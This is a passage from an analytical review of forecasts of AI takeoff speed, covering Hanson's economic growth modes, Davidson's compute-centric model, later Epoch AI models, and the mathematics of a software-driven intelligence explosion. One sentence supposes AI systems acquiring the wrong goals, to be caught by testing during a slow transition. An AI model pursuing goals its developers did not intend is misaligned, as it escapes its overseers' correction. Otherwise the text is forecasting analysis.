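The dates are spread over two centuries, and three of them had already passed when Hanson wrote. By the second method, the next mode was late because output had doubled more times under industry than under hunting or farming. That result depends on an adjustment by DeLong. About three-quarters of world spending goes on goods that did not exist in 1800, so DeLong, "somewhat arbitrarily", multiplied the growth in output per head since then by an extra factor of four, which adds two doublings. Without them, industry would have had about 7.2 doublings by 2000, fewer than hunting or farming, and the next mode would not have been late by this method.

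Hanson also checked what his formulas would have predicted from data up to 1900. The four-term sum gave 35-fold growth over the following century, compared with an actual 37-fold. The CES formula gave only 22-fold, mainly because it put the industrial transition at about 2060 instead of 2020, but its estimate of the final doubling time was 6.4 years, close to the later estimate of 6.3. Hanson concluded that the method was worse at predicting timing than growth rates. The same would have been true for the imaginary forecaster of 1700, who would have expected industry to become dominant only in about AD 3200 if he had assumed that farming would last for as many doublings as hunting.

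In a separate paper, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson modelled investment supply and demand and found that the economy might move into a fast mode in roughly another century and a half, or sooner if some technology greatly raised the return on investment. A reader of Overcoming Bias complained that "within a century or so" was not much of a prediction, since if growth jumped in 2130, Hanson would be right but most of the people who had heard him would be dead. The complaint is fair about the date, but the claim about speed is easier to test, because a transition that raised growth only slightly would count against it whenever it came.

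### The economy has a threshold too

Counting doublings instead of years makes sense if the economy's size determines when a new mode becomes possible. Hanson needed a link like this to explain why the economy had not grown faster all along if it could. The simplest explanation he found among existing models was that a new mode cannot work in an economy below a certain size, density or level of technology, much as a factory that makes only pins needs enough people to buy them. In another version, finding a new mode is partly a matter of chance, and a bigger economy makes more attempts, so somebody will probably find one around the time the economy reaches a certain size.

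Hanson's comparison therefore has a threshold, as Yudkowsky's does, and in both cases slow and steady growth can lead to an abrupt change. Physicists can calculate the critical size of a pile from the properties of uranium, but no theory gives the critical size of an economy. The only guide is how much output grew under earlier modes, which was about 480-fold under hunting and 190-fold under farming. Under industry, it had already grown nearly 600-fold by 2000, with DeLong's adjustment.

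The two comparisons differ more after the threshold. The reaction in a supercritical pile keeps growing until something lowers k, and the FOOM debate was about a loop that speeds up as it runs. In Hanson's model, the economy settles into a new constant doubling time and does not accelerate again until another mode begins.

The model also allows for advance warning of a new growth mode. If the mode exists on a small scale before it dominates, people could find it by looking for something that already grows at the new rate. Hanson's example was science, where the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750. At that time, world output took about a century to double. He tentatively suggested that the industrial mode began with specialists who spread knowledge through journals and societies.

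In 2000 Hanson pointed to computer hardware, which had doubled every one to two years for decades, as a sign that much faster growth was possible. If hardware is the start of the next mode, output should end up doubling every year or two, not every two weeks. But most fast-growing parts of the economy never change its overall growth rate, because they slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them. So fast growth in one industry is weak evidence that a new mode has begun.

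### Why machine labour

Hanson turned to the cause in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a June 2008 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He first explained why growth is usually steady. A tractor or a building has thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement to one part improves the whole only a little. The world economy has more parts than anything else people have made, and small gains in all of them average out to steady growth. From 1950 to 2003, no single technology had a visible effect on world growth.

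The cause of a new mode therefore has to affect nearly everything. Farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each make up only a small share of a rich economy. Hanson thought that even radical nanotechnology would mainly lower the cost of capital in manufacturing, which was less than 10% of US output. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and much of the rest pays for labour indirectly, so machines that could replace human labour would be a big enough change.

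Machines had been replacing people for centuries without causing explosive growth, so Hanson also had to explain why this time would be different. He compared jobs to a landscape that the sea is slowly flooding, where the tasks under water are the ones machines do best. So far the water has covered a little land at a time, which has usually made the remaining human tasks more valuable. But if many jobs lie on a wide plateau just above the water, a small improvement in machines would flood all of them at once.

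Hanson gave three reasons why growth would then speed up. Companies can build machine workers much faster than parents can raise and educate children, which alone could double or quadruple growth rates. The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, and the cost of labour would fall with it. Finally, faster growth would bring more money and more users to computing, which would improve it faster still.

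The last reason is a feedback loop like the one Yudkowsky had in mind, but Hanson's forecast does not depend on machines becoming smarter. He said that machines able to do most important mental tasks as well as people would be enough, so in principle the economy could take off before intelligence does.

In 2008 Hanson expected such machines to come from whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in detail and running a model of it on a computer. The first such machine might cost many billions of dollars to build, its first copy only millions, and its millionth copy perhaps thousands or less. A commenter on his post announcing the article replied that other kinds of AI would come long before emulation was possible, just as people had built aeroplanes and not mechanical birds. The argument about wages works for either kind of machine.

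Growth is much slower in an explicit model of machine labour than the historical pattern suggests. In a passage the same sceptical reader quoted from another of Hanson's papers, world output grows 4.3% a year without machine intelligence and 45% a year with it, which doubles output every 18 months. That is about ten times faster than today, but more than thirty times slower than a doubling every two weeks.

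### The forecast in 2008 and since

A few months before the debate, Hanson made the historical argument on Overcoming Bias in *Outside View of Singularity*. An inside view is a forecast based on the details of the case at hand, and an outside view is one based on the statistics of similar cases. He thought nearly all writing about a singularity took an inside view, and that errors build up quickly in such reasoning. His outside view was that the next transition might be overdue, would take a few years at most, and would lead to a doubling time of a week to a month. He also expected only moderate inequality between those who joined the new mode early and everyone else.

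The estimate of a few years comes from the earlier transitions, each of which took less time than the old mode took to double. Farming took a few millennia to replace a mode that doubled every quarter of a million years, and industry took a few centuries to replace one that doubled every 900 years. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, if the next transition were as gradual as the industrial one, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change, and might grow a million-fold within two more years.

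The article's arithmetic is inconsistent. It gives the current doubling time as 15 years and the past speed-ups as 60-fold and 250-fold. Dividing 15 years by those numbers gives a range of three weeks to three months, but the published range is a week to a month. That range fits the 6.3-year doubling time in the May 2000 paper much better, since 6.3 years divided by 250 and by 60 is 1.3 and 5.5 weeks. The forecast therefore seemed to start from observed growth but apparently used a growth rate that the economy had not yet reached.

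Hanson's 2023 figures are closer to the observed rate. In *AI Risk Again*, published that March after ChatGPT had alarmed many people, Hanson (2023) wrote that if past trends continued, the world economy would probably enter a transition in the next few centuries. The transition would last roughly a decade, after which output might double every few months or faster. He still thought AI was the most likely cause, "perhaps in the form of brain emulations, but perhaps also in more alien forms", and noted that a fully automated factory could already double itself in a few months. He added that another, even faster mode might plausibly follow within a year or two.

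| Date of forecast | Arrival of the next mode | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | within 50 years or so | one month to four years |
| May 2000 | within the next century | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| December 2000 | within the next century | days |
| 2008 | perhaps overdue, or by about 2075 | a week to a month |
| March 2023 | in the next few centuries | a few months or less |

The historical record changed very little over these 25 years, so most of the change in Hanson's estimates comes from how he read it. In 2023 he gave the current doubling time as 15 years, whereas the May 2000 fit implies about 12.5 years by 2020 and a shorter time every year after that. This is a reason to prefer his later estimate of a few months for the next growth mode's doubling time to the earlier estimate of two weeks.

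"The next few centuries" is a long time by the standards of people who work on AI. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu said in the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* that extrapolating from the small share of the economy that AI has automated, as Hanson likes to do, gives an answer of centuries. They disagreed with that approach and preferred to ask how many core abilities AI systems still lacked and how quickly the systems had gained such abilities over the past 10 or 15 years.

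Hanson thought a decade-long transition would give ordinary testing plenty of time to reveal AI systems with the wrong goals. A decade is far longer than the hours or weeks Yudkowsky had in mind. But on Hanson's 2008 timetable, most of the growth comes in the last two years, and if a company found a problem in year three, the economy would be much larger by the time people agreed on what to do about it.

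One reply, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, questioned whether the trend could be used to predict anything about AI. It argues that to work out whether a 100-megaton bomb falling on New York would kill everyone on Earth, you would look at the bomb's physical and economic effects, and it would be irrelevant that past changes in the economy took much longer than an explosion. The reply then compares the present situation with a pile of uranium whose k is about to pass 1, and asks for a rule on when to extrapolate from economic eras, which Hanson's post did not supply. A comment under the reply objected that it offered no other basis for estimating the speed of takeoff. Goetz had wanted such a basis from Yudkowsky in 2008.

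## Compute-centric models: a fast but continuous takeoff

Goetz had asked in 2008 for equations with specific numbers in them, and Tom Davidson published a full set in 2023. His report for Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023), simulated how AI progress would speed up as AI took over more of the work behind it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, coded the model and built a website, introduced in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, where readers can enter their own numbers. Several of the report's inputs are now out of date, but later models still use much of its structure.

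Davidson asked how many years would pass between the point when AI could "readily automate" a fifth of all cognitive tasks and the point when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. For a plumber, working out why a pipe leaks is a cognitive task, but turning a wrench is not. Tasks count in proportion to what people earned from doing them in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means that there would also be enough computing power to replace everyone doing the task.

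He admitted that 20% was a fairly arbitrary starting point. One success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, and AI might already have transformed the economy by 50%. About half of the world's output of roughly $100 trillion a year pays for labour, so AI that could do 20% of the work could add about $10 trillion a year.

Davidson calls the period from 20% to 100% takeoff, but it ends roughly where takeoff in the FOOM debate begins, with AI at human level. It can be called the crossing instead, since he wrote of "crossing" a gap. He guessed that going from human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability would take less than a year, mainly because AI systems could then do more than ten times as much software research as people had been doing.

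### The gap and the speed

The model assumes that an AI system's ability depends on the effective compute used to train it, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If new algorithms are twice as efficient, a developer gets the same system from half the arithmetic. For the largest training run,

effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

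Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add. The crossing time is the gap in effective compute between 20% and 100%, divided by the growth rate of effective compute. The full text, *Takeoff speeds report*, gives an example in which the more capable system needs a million times the effective compute of the weaker one. If spending grows at 30% a year and hardware and software at 40% each, all compounded continuously, effective compute grows at 110% a year, and the millionfold increase takes about 13 years.

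Hanson uses an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which a landscape slowly floods as machines learn more tasks. The gap is how much further the water must rise to cover all the land once it has covered a fifth. If most jobs lie at about the same height, the gap is small.

Nobody can measure the gap, so *Takeoff speeds report* collects indirect evidence. In people, a 10% larger brain is associated with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase in brain size is about 24 such steps, or 110 IQ points, enough to go from 45 to 155. A tenfold larger AI model needs about 100 times the training compute, because larger models work best with more data, so this suggests a gap of about 100. But the IQ comparison ignores that machines become good at some tasks long before others. A calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head.

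OpenAI's language models suggest a larger gap. GPT-3 took about 300 times the computation of GPT-2, and in its summary of the report, Open Philanthropy guesses that AI might need two more improvements of that size to get from 20% to 100%. That would make the gap a factor of about 100,000. But the gap may be smaller, because a company can't easily hand over a fifth of a job whose parts all depend on one another. AI that can usefully do part of a job may be only a little weaker than AI that can do all of it. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000, and he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

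### Three loops with diminishing returns

The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe three feedback loops. Better AI automates more tasks, which raises output and therefore investment in better AI. Better AI also speeds up research on chips, which makes computation cheaper, and research on algorithms, which lets each unit of computation achieve more.

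The model takes the returns to research from growth economics. Each doubling of cumulative hardware research doubles computation per dollar about five times. For software efficiency, the figure is 1.25, which is r, the returns to software research. Even so, each doubling of software efficiency takes 74% more research than the one before, and each doubling of computation per dollar takes 15% more. On a fixed budget, progress would keep slowing down. It can hold its pace only if research effort grows, and AI is a new source of effort.

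Davidson calculated how much effort AI adds with the same type of formula that Hanson had fitted to economic history. Suppose AI has automated a share x of research tasks. People can then concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, but the extra work adds less and less because the remaining human tasks limit output. An exponent in the formula sets the strength of this limit. Davidson guessed −0.5, which makes the largest possible gain 1/(1 − x)³.

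| Share of tasks automated | Smallest gain in output | Largest gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

Research requires more than thinking, since part of hardware research needs equipment and software research needs computing power for experiments. Open Philanthropy's summary includes a "wild guess" that unlimited AI workers with no extra equipment could speed up hardware research about 100-fold but raise world output only sixfold.

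### From eight years to three

The report's best-guess run starts with how much people would invest after "wake up", Davidson's term for the moment when they have seen what AI can do. The first calculation leaves out any help from AI.

| Input after wake-up | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run, until it reaches a cap | 72% |
| World spending on AI chips | 22% |
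| Computation per dollar | about 23%, then rising |
| Software efficiency | 31% |

(The summary describes the first row as tripling every year, but its totals fit 72%, which is closer to doubling.) Together these rates increase effective compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, falling to about 0.4 once the share of chips reaches its cap. Hardware improves slowly at first despite a jump in research spending, because its level depends on all past research, and a few years of higher spending add little to that total.

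A gap of 10,000 is four tenfold increases. Using a larger share of the world's chips provides one of them, and the other three take about eight years at a rate of 0.4 tenfold increases a year. Adding the full model's extra details and bottlenecks raises the time to 12 years, and adding AI's own contribution to research and output then cuts it to five.

Davidson's headline figure of about three years comes from 10,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from a plausible range. He discards combinations of inputs which imply that the AI of the time could already do more than 1% of the economy's work. This tends to remove large gaps, so the median gap falls from a factor of 10,000 to about 2,000, and the median time to cross it falls to four years. The median drops by another year, to about three, because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In that case,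 AI would already be speeding up its own development by the time it could do 20% of the economy's work.

| Years from 20% to 100% | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations, whole economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Simulations, AI research only | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Simulations with lower training requirements, whole economy | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's own beliefs, whole economy | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

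His own range is wider than the model's at both ends, because he thought AI might improve in a sudden jump that the model can't represent, and also that delays the model leaves out might slow the takeoff.

### What becomes of the pile and the growth modes

The smallest gain from automation, 1/(1 − x), has the same form as the multiplier of a subcritical pile, 1/(1 − k), with human researchers corresponding to the outside neutron source. However, the gain comes from people concentrating on fewer tasks, not from one improvement triggering another. The share of tasks automated rises continuously to 100%, with no equivalent of Yudkowsky's layer 57, at which the behaviour suddenly changes. One threshold remains, in r, which determines whether software progress could accelerate on fixed hardware.

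Hanson's new growth mode turns into a transition whose length follows from the inputs and not from the length of earlier transitions. In the simulations, the median doubling times fall like this:

| Years before AI could automate all cognitive tasks | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 3.1 years | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Software efficiency | 2.9 years | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
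| World output | 21.1 years | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

In his 2008 article, Hanson had output doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change, which is not far from the bottom row. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the simulations assume that companies use AI as soon as it is good enough, and Davidson thought the simulated growth rates for output were too high. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guessed that AI use would take about ten years to rise from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, if the AI did what people wanted. That is close to the decade Hanson gave in 2023. However, Davidson's model doesn't forecast a new steady growth rate afterward. Growth in hardware and software eventually slows because he gave both a ceiling.

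### How gradual progress can take only a few years

Davidson used a toy model to explain why AI's help shortens the crossing so much. It treats the share of tasks still to automate as a distance, which research covers at a speed of 1 divided by the remaining share. The crossing starts with a distance of 0.8 left. At a constant speed of 1 it would take 0.8 units of time, but with the speed rising it takes 0.32, a 2.5-fold speedup that matches the full simulations. The speed rises without any jump, but the second half of the distance takes only a third as long as the first, so the pace of the first half would be a poor guide to the second.

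Rising investment also speeds up takeoff. When *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* came out, the world was spending about $100 billion a year on hardware research and $20 billion on AI software research. That was little compared with the $10 trillion a year that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add, so there was a lot of room to spend more. Developers could also use more of the chips that already existed. When AI goes from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in under a year, developers cover much of the gap by putting a larger share of the world's chips into one training run.

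Many people believe that AI systems short of human level will be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, and that human-level AI doesn't need an extremely large amount of computation. If both are true, investment should surge and the systems should speed up research, so it is difficult to see how the crossing from such systems to human-level AI could take decades. Davidson found it hard to get a crossing of more than ten years without assuming that human-level AI would have taken at least 10³⁸ operations to train with 2020's algorithms, a hundred times his median estimate. People who expect a crossing of several decades therefore have to expect human-level AI to be very hard to build.

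### Objections and replies

Davidson listed the size of the gap as the second most important input for the length of the crossing, after the amount of computation that human-level AI needs. In the slides, a gap of 10 with fast progress gives a crossing of about half a year, and a gap of 100 million with slow progress gives 16 years. A critic could fairly call the three-year median a guess about the gap passed through some equations, although the equations do rule out certain combinations of beliefs, such as the one above.

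In chess, Go and draughts, AI took decades to go from the level of human beginners to beating the best players, which is another reason to question whether it would get through most of the economy's tasks in three years. Open Philanthropy's summary argues that those projects had less investment and no help from AI research assistants, and that the relevant range runs from the weakest paid professionals to the best, excluding amateurs. For Go, *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that getting from just below professional level to the top takes 3 to 30 times the training compute. But Go is one game, and the economy contains many, far more varied tasks. Davidson called the question very important and left it open.

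A detailed review, which its author published at Davidson's encouragement, gave five independent reasons to expect human-level AI later than the model does:

- AI-written text would spoil the data that developers train on, and copyright cases might take some of it away.
- Scaling up 2020-era methods would not produce common sense or abstract reasoning.
- Automation would raise output by less than the model assumes.
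- Adding researchers speeds up research less than the model assumes.
- A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could cost the chip industry about 20 months.

The fourth point is the easiest to check, because the model has a parameter for it. At the report's setting of 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. The reviewer thought the parameter should be much lower. At 0.1, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by only 7%, and full automation moves from 2040 to 2045, a small delay for such an extreme setting. One commenter also objected that if AI wrote the code and the same people simply worked twice as fast, there would be no more people working in parallel, so the penalty for parallel work should not apply. The reviewer's second point looks weaker now, since AI systems reason far better than those of 2023. All five points are mainly about when human-level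 AI arrives, whereas the length of the crossing depends on what happens after AI reaches 20%.

Training compute may not be the right driver of progress to model. The model assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train human-level AI with 2020's ideas, and that later discoveries only reduce that amount. If progress depends on a new kind of algorithm, as Yudkowsky's account allows, it might come in a leap that a curve of effective compute would not show. Davidson gave about a 6% chance to a jump around human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress. The model also leaves out data and the simulated environments in which AI systems train.

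Computation used after training poses a similar problem. OpenAI had found that letting a model write 100 solutions to a maths problem and pick the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson thought that using more computation in this way could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and his model has a setting for it. Since then companies have built reasoning models, which spend much longer on each problem. The largest training run has also become a poor guide to what a company spends on computing. GPT-4.5 cost an estimated $400 million to train, while OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024.

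### What has changed since 2023

Effective compute has grown much faster than the model assumed. The original website had it growing about 2.5-fold a year, but by early 2025 Epoch AI's estimates implied about twelvefold, with computation growing four to five times a year and algorithms becoming three times as efficient. The slides were closer, putting growth over the previous decade at about tenfold a year. Davidson had deliberately assumed that software for human-level AI would double in efficiency only every two and a half years, whereas threefold annual growth means doubling every seven or eight months. Investors also woke up to AI sooner than he expected. His best guess for this wake-up was around 2034, but spending on AI was already surging by early 2025.

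An update to the model in early 2025 used the faster trends and moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. It then assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and used Davidson's gap to work out how much more effective compute full automation would need. This lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ operations to about 2 × 10³² and moved the date to 2028. The 2034 date is better supported because the change behind it rests on measurements, while the 2028 date also depends on the 2.5%, which is a rough estimate, and on the gap, which is as uncertain as it was in 2023. People can begin to measure how much AI research AI now does, which would replace the 2.5%, the weakest number in the update.

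Epoch AI released a successor, *GATE*, in March 2025. It keeps the feedback from hardware and software research but adds costs for building up computing and other capital quickly. Davidson had assumed one growth rate for investment before wake-up and another after it, and listed this as a weakness. In *GATE*, investors look ahead and spend according to the returns they expect. Epoch AI found that under this assumption investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time, before AI had produced much value. Actual spending has risen steeply but is still far below that, so real investors are either less sure about automation than the ones in the model or less able to act on it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the model, thought it showed better than earlier models how companies earn money from automation and invest it in chip factories.

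Another newer model doesn't use the guess about 20%. It starts from the length of task that AI systems can complete, which has been growing steadily, and estimates how that length has risen with effective compute. It extends this relationship to the point where AI could do all the coding in an AI company, and sets the share of coding automated at each lower level of effective compute to match. This replaces the guess about the gap with a guess about how long a task an automated coder must be able to handle, but researchers can check task lengths against each new AI system.

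## Software feedback: when does AI research speed itself up without more hardware?

Once AI systems can do AI research as well as people, a developer could have a vast research staff but only the chips it already owns. New chip factories and data centres take years to build, whereas a developer can start using a better algorithm almost immediately. The quickest route to a fast takeoff would therefore be software alone. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call this a software-driven intelligence explosion in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

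Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. But each improvement uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

### An equation from growth economics

The usual way to compare the two effects starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how technology grows. In the notation that Toby Ord uses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it is

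dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

For AI research, A is software efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets how productive each researcher is. λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and if it is 0.8, progress is only 1.74 times as fast. β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate of software efficiency falls by 29% each time efficiency doubles.

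Whenever β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers makes smaller and smaller percentage gains. Jones argued that technology has grown steadily because the number of researchers has grown too, since better technology supports a larger population.

AI researchers can multiply much faster than people. If C is the amount of computing power devoted to running them, then L = C · A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

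dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, growth is hyperbolic when the exponent on A is above 1, which happens exactly when λ/β is above 1.

λ/β is r, the returns to software research. For efficiency to grow at a steady percentage rate, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so efficiency doubles λ/β times for every doubling of research effort. Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. His r is always on the same side of 1 as λ/β, but the values differ. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, his r is 1.3 and λ/β is 1.6.

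With those values, each doubling of efficiency takes 0.81 times as long as the last, and all the doublings together take about 5.3 times as long as the first. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. The table gives the total time in both cases, measured in units of the first doubling's length.

| Improvement in efficiency | r = 1.6 | r = 1 | r = 0.625 |
|---|---|---|---|
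| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 3.4 | 5 | 7.9 |
| 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 4.7 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000-fold (20 doublings) | 5.2 | 20 | 273 |

If the first doubling took seven months, software would become a thousand times as efficient in under three years at r = 1.6, and in almost 18 years at r = 0.625.

However, r alone does not determine how quickly progress accelerates, because r is the ratio of λ to β and the acceleration depends on their difference. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.25, r is still 1.6, but each doubling takes 0.90 times as long as the last, and the whole series takes about ten times as long as the first doubling.

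The model also leaves out any increase in the AI researchers' intelligence. A measures efficiency, so the explosion is in their number. Ord calls this a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that was the better use of its time.

### How r compares with k

Like the multiplication factor of a nuclear pile, r has a threshold at 1, but r behaves differently from the multiplication factor both above and below it.

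| | Below 1 | Exactly 1 | Above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k, in a pile with no outside source | dies away | holds steady | grows exponentially |
| r, in software on fixed hardware | keeps improving, with each doubling slower | grows exponentially | grows hyperbolically |

This is because k is the number of further fissions each fission causes, while r is the number of further doublings each doubling causes. If r is above 1, the number of doublings multiplies, and the quantity grows faster than any exponential. At r = 1, software research already grows exponentially, as a supercritical pile does.

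Crossing the threshold also changes less at first than it did in Fermi's pile. If λ is 0.8, then once software has become a thousand times as efficient, a doubling takes about 23% less time than at the start when r = 1.05, and about 34% more when r = 0.95. The two cases would be hard to tell apart during the first few doublings. Yudkowsky's keyhole, the range in which progress looks neither flat nor explosive, is therefore fairly wide in this model, at least for the first thousandfold improvement.

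To a first approximation, r describes how hard software research is, so developers don't push it past 1 by adding something, as Fermi did by adding layers to his pile. It may have been above 1 for years without any acceleration, because the feedback loop was mostly disconnected. People did the research, and their numbers did not depend on how efficient the software was. AI connects the loop by taking over the research.

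Economists developed this equation to explain why growth is steady, and it belongs to the same body of theory as the loop between population and invention that Hanson mentioned in 2008. When the researchers are software, the equation has a threshold like Yudkowsky's. Hanson's complaint that explosive models are much more common than explosions still applies, but people can try to measure r, unlike Yudkowsky's average number of further improvements.

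### Estimates of r

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) used evidence on how quickly research effort has improved AI algorithms to conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. A later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, added estimates of the initial speed-up from automating research and of how far software could improve before reaching its limits. Both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, so they are not independent evidence that r is above 1.

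Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho as evidence that r could be above 1, but describe it as imperfect and mixed across contexts.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill give newer estimates of r in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research, with substantial uncertainty. Davidson's 2023 figure of 1.25 is near the bottom of that range.

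Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. The equation gives a similar answer of 2.7 years if λ − β is 0.3 and software efficiency is tripling every year when the loop starts. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI progress beyond human level, cites a newer estimate that software efficiency is growing about sixfold a year, which would shorten this to 1.7 years.

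In outline, researchers estimate r by dividing the rate of software improvement by the growth rate of research effort. If the number of researchers doubled every year while software efficiency tripled, which is about 1.6 doublings, r would be about 1.6.

But companies were also buying far more computing power during those years. Suppose research compute quadrupled annually, and compute and labour counted equally towards research effort. Effort would then have grown by 1.5 doublings a year instead of one, so each doubling of effort would have produced about 1.06 doublings of efficiency. Doubling labour alone would have produced about half that, or 0.53. The same history would therefore give a value well above 1 if we counted only researchers, and well below 1 if we gave compute half the weight.

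These numbers are made up, but real estimates of r face the same problem. Chan and colleagues say that a good estimate needs data on how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Companies mostly keep this data private.

### Do diminishing returns rule it out?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies put far more labour and money into them. Thorstad argues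 that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the easy ideas run out no matter who is looking for them.

He is right about that, and the equation includes β for this reason. But r can be well above 1 even when research productivity falls, as his own semiconductor example shows. Research became 18 times less productive over 43 years, so the industry needed about 18 times the effort, or a little over four doublings, to keep the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times in that period, which is roughly five doublings for each doubling of effort, the same figure Davidson used for hardware in 2023. At that rate, progress would have accelerated if chips had been able to supply all the labour for their own improvement.

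The objection that returns have to stay high is harder to answer. Thorstad grants that early research often has constant or even increasing returns, but expects them to fall later. A 1960 model fitted a hyperbola to world population and predicted that it would become infinite in 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Estimates of r from the past decade of AI research could be just as misleading about the next thousandfold improvement.

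A modest decline in returns would end an explosion early. Suppose λ − β starts at 0.3, as in the accelerating case above, and falls by 0.05 with every doubling of efficiency. Progress would speed up for six doublings, reach about twice its original pace, and then start to slow. Software would be 64 times as efficient by then, a large gain but well short of an explosion.

Genewein and colleagues, citing Thorstad, also call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. They note that in finite natural systems, frictions usually slow growth long before it approaches infinity, producing an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows where AI research is on such a curve. Past data can help show whether software progress would accelerate once AI did the research, but they are a much poorer guide to where it would stop.

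Thorstad's remaining argument is that even a huge increase in efficiency might make AI only somewhat more intelligent, because exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. This depends partly on the scale used to measure performance, as it did when Vassar and Goetz argued about chess programs in 2008. Ord points out that a chess player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, in which a player who is twice as strong has 2-to-1 odds of winning. A program whose Elo rating rises linearly is therefore getting exponentially better by the basic measure, and it is unclear which description is right.

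But the number of AI researchers could explode without any of them becoming cleverer, so Thorstad's point does not affect r directly. It matters for what the explosion would lead to. A billion copies of a competent researcher would do a lot of work, but they might never have an idea that a single copy could not have had.

### Could a fixed stock of chips test all the new ideas?

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI can do the work of top human researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. These companies now employ thousands. If labour were the only input to research, a thousandfold increase would immediately make progress about 250 times as fast at λ = 0.8. That seems too high, and the most obvious omission is the chips needed for experiments to test whether new algorithms work.

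Whether AI research can speed itself up without more hardware depends on how well labour can substitute for compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose compute and labour count equally at first, and labour then grows a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2, total research effort grows about 30-fold, because careful thought about which experiments to run can make up for running few of them. If σ is 0.5, effort cannot double, however much labour the developer adds.

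Whitfill and Wu worked out what each possibility means for an explosion on fixed hardware. The table gives their conditions in terms of r and β (they write φ for 1 − β), where γ is the weight of compute in research.

| How compute and labour combine | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Either can largely replace the other (σ above 1) | r above 1 |
| In between (σ exactly 1) | r × (1 − γ) above 1 |
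| Each needs the other (σ below 1) | β below 0, so ideas get easier to find |

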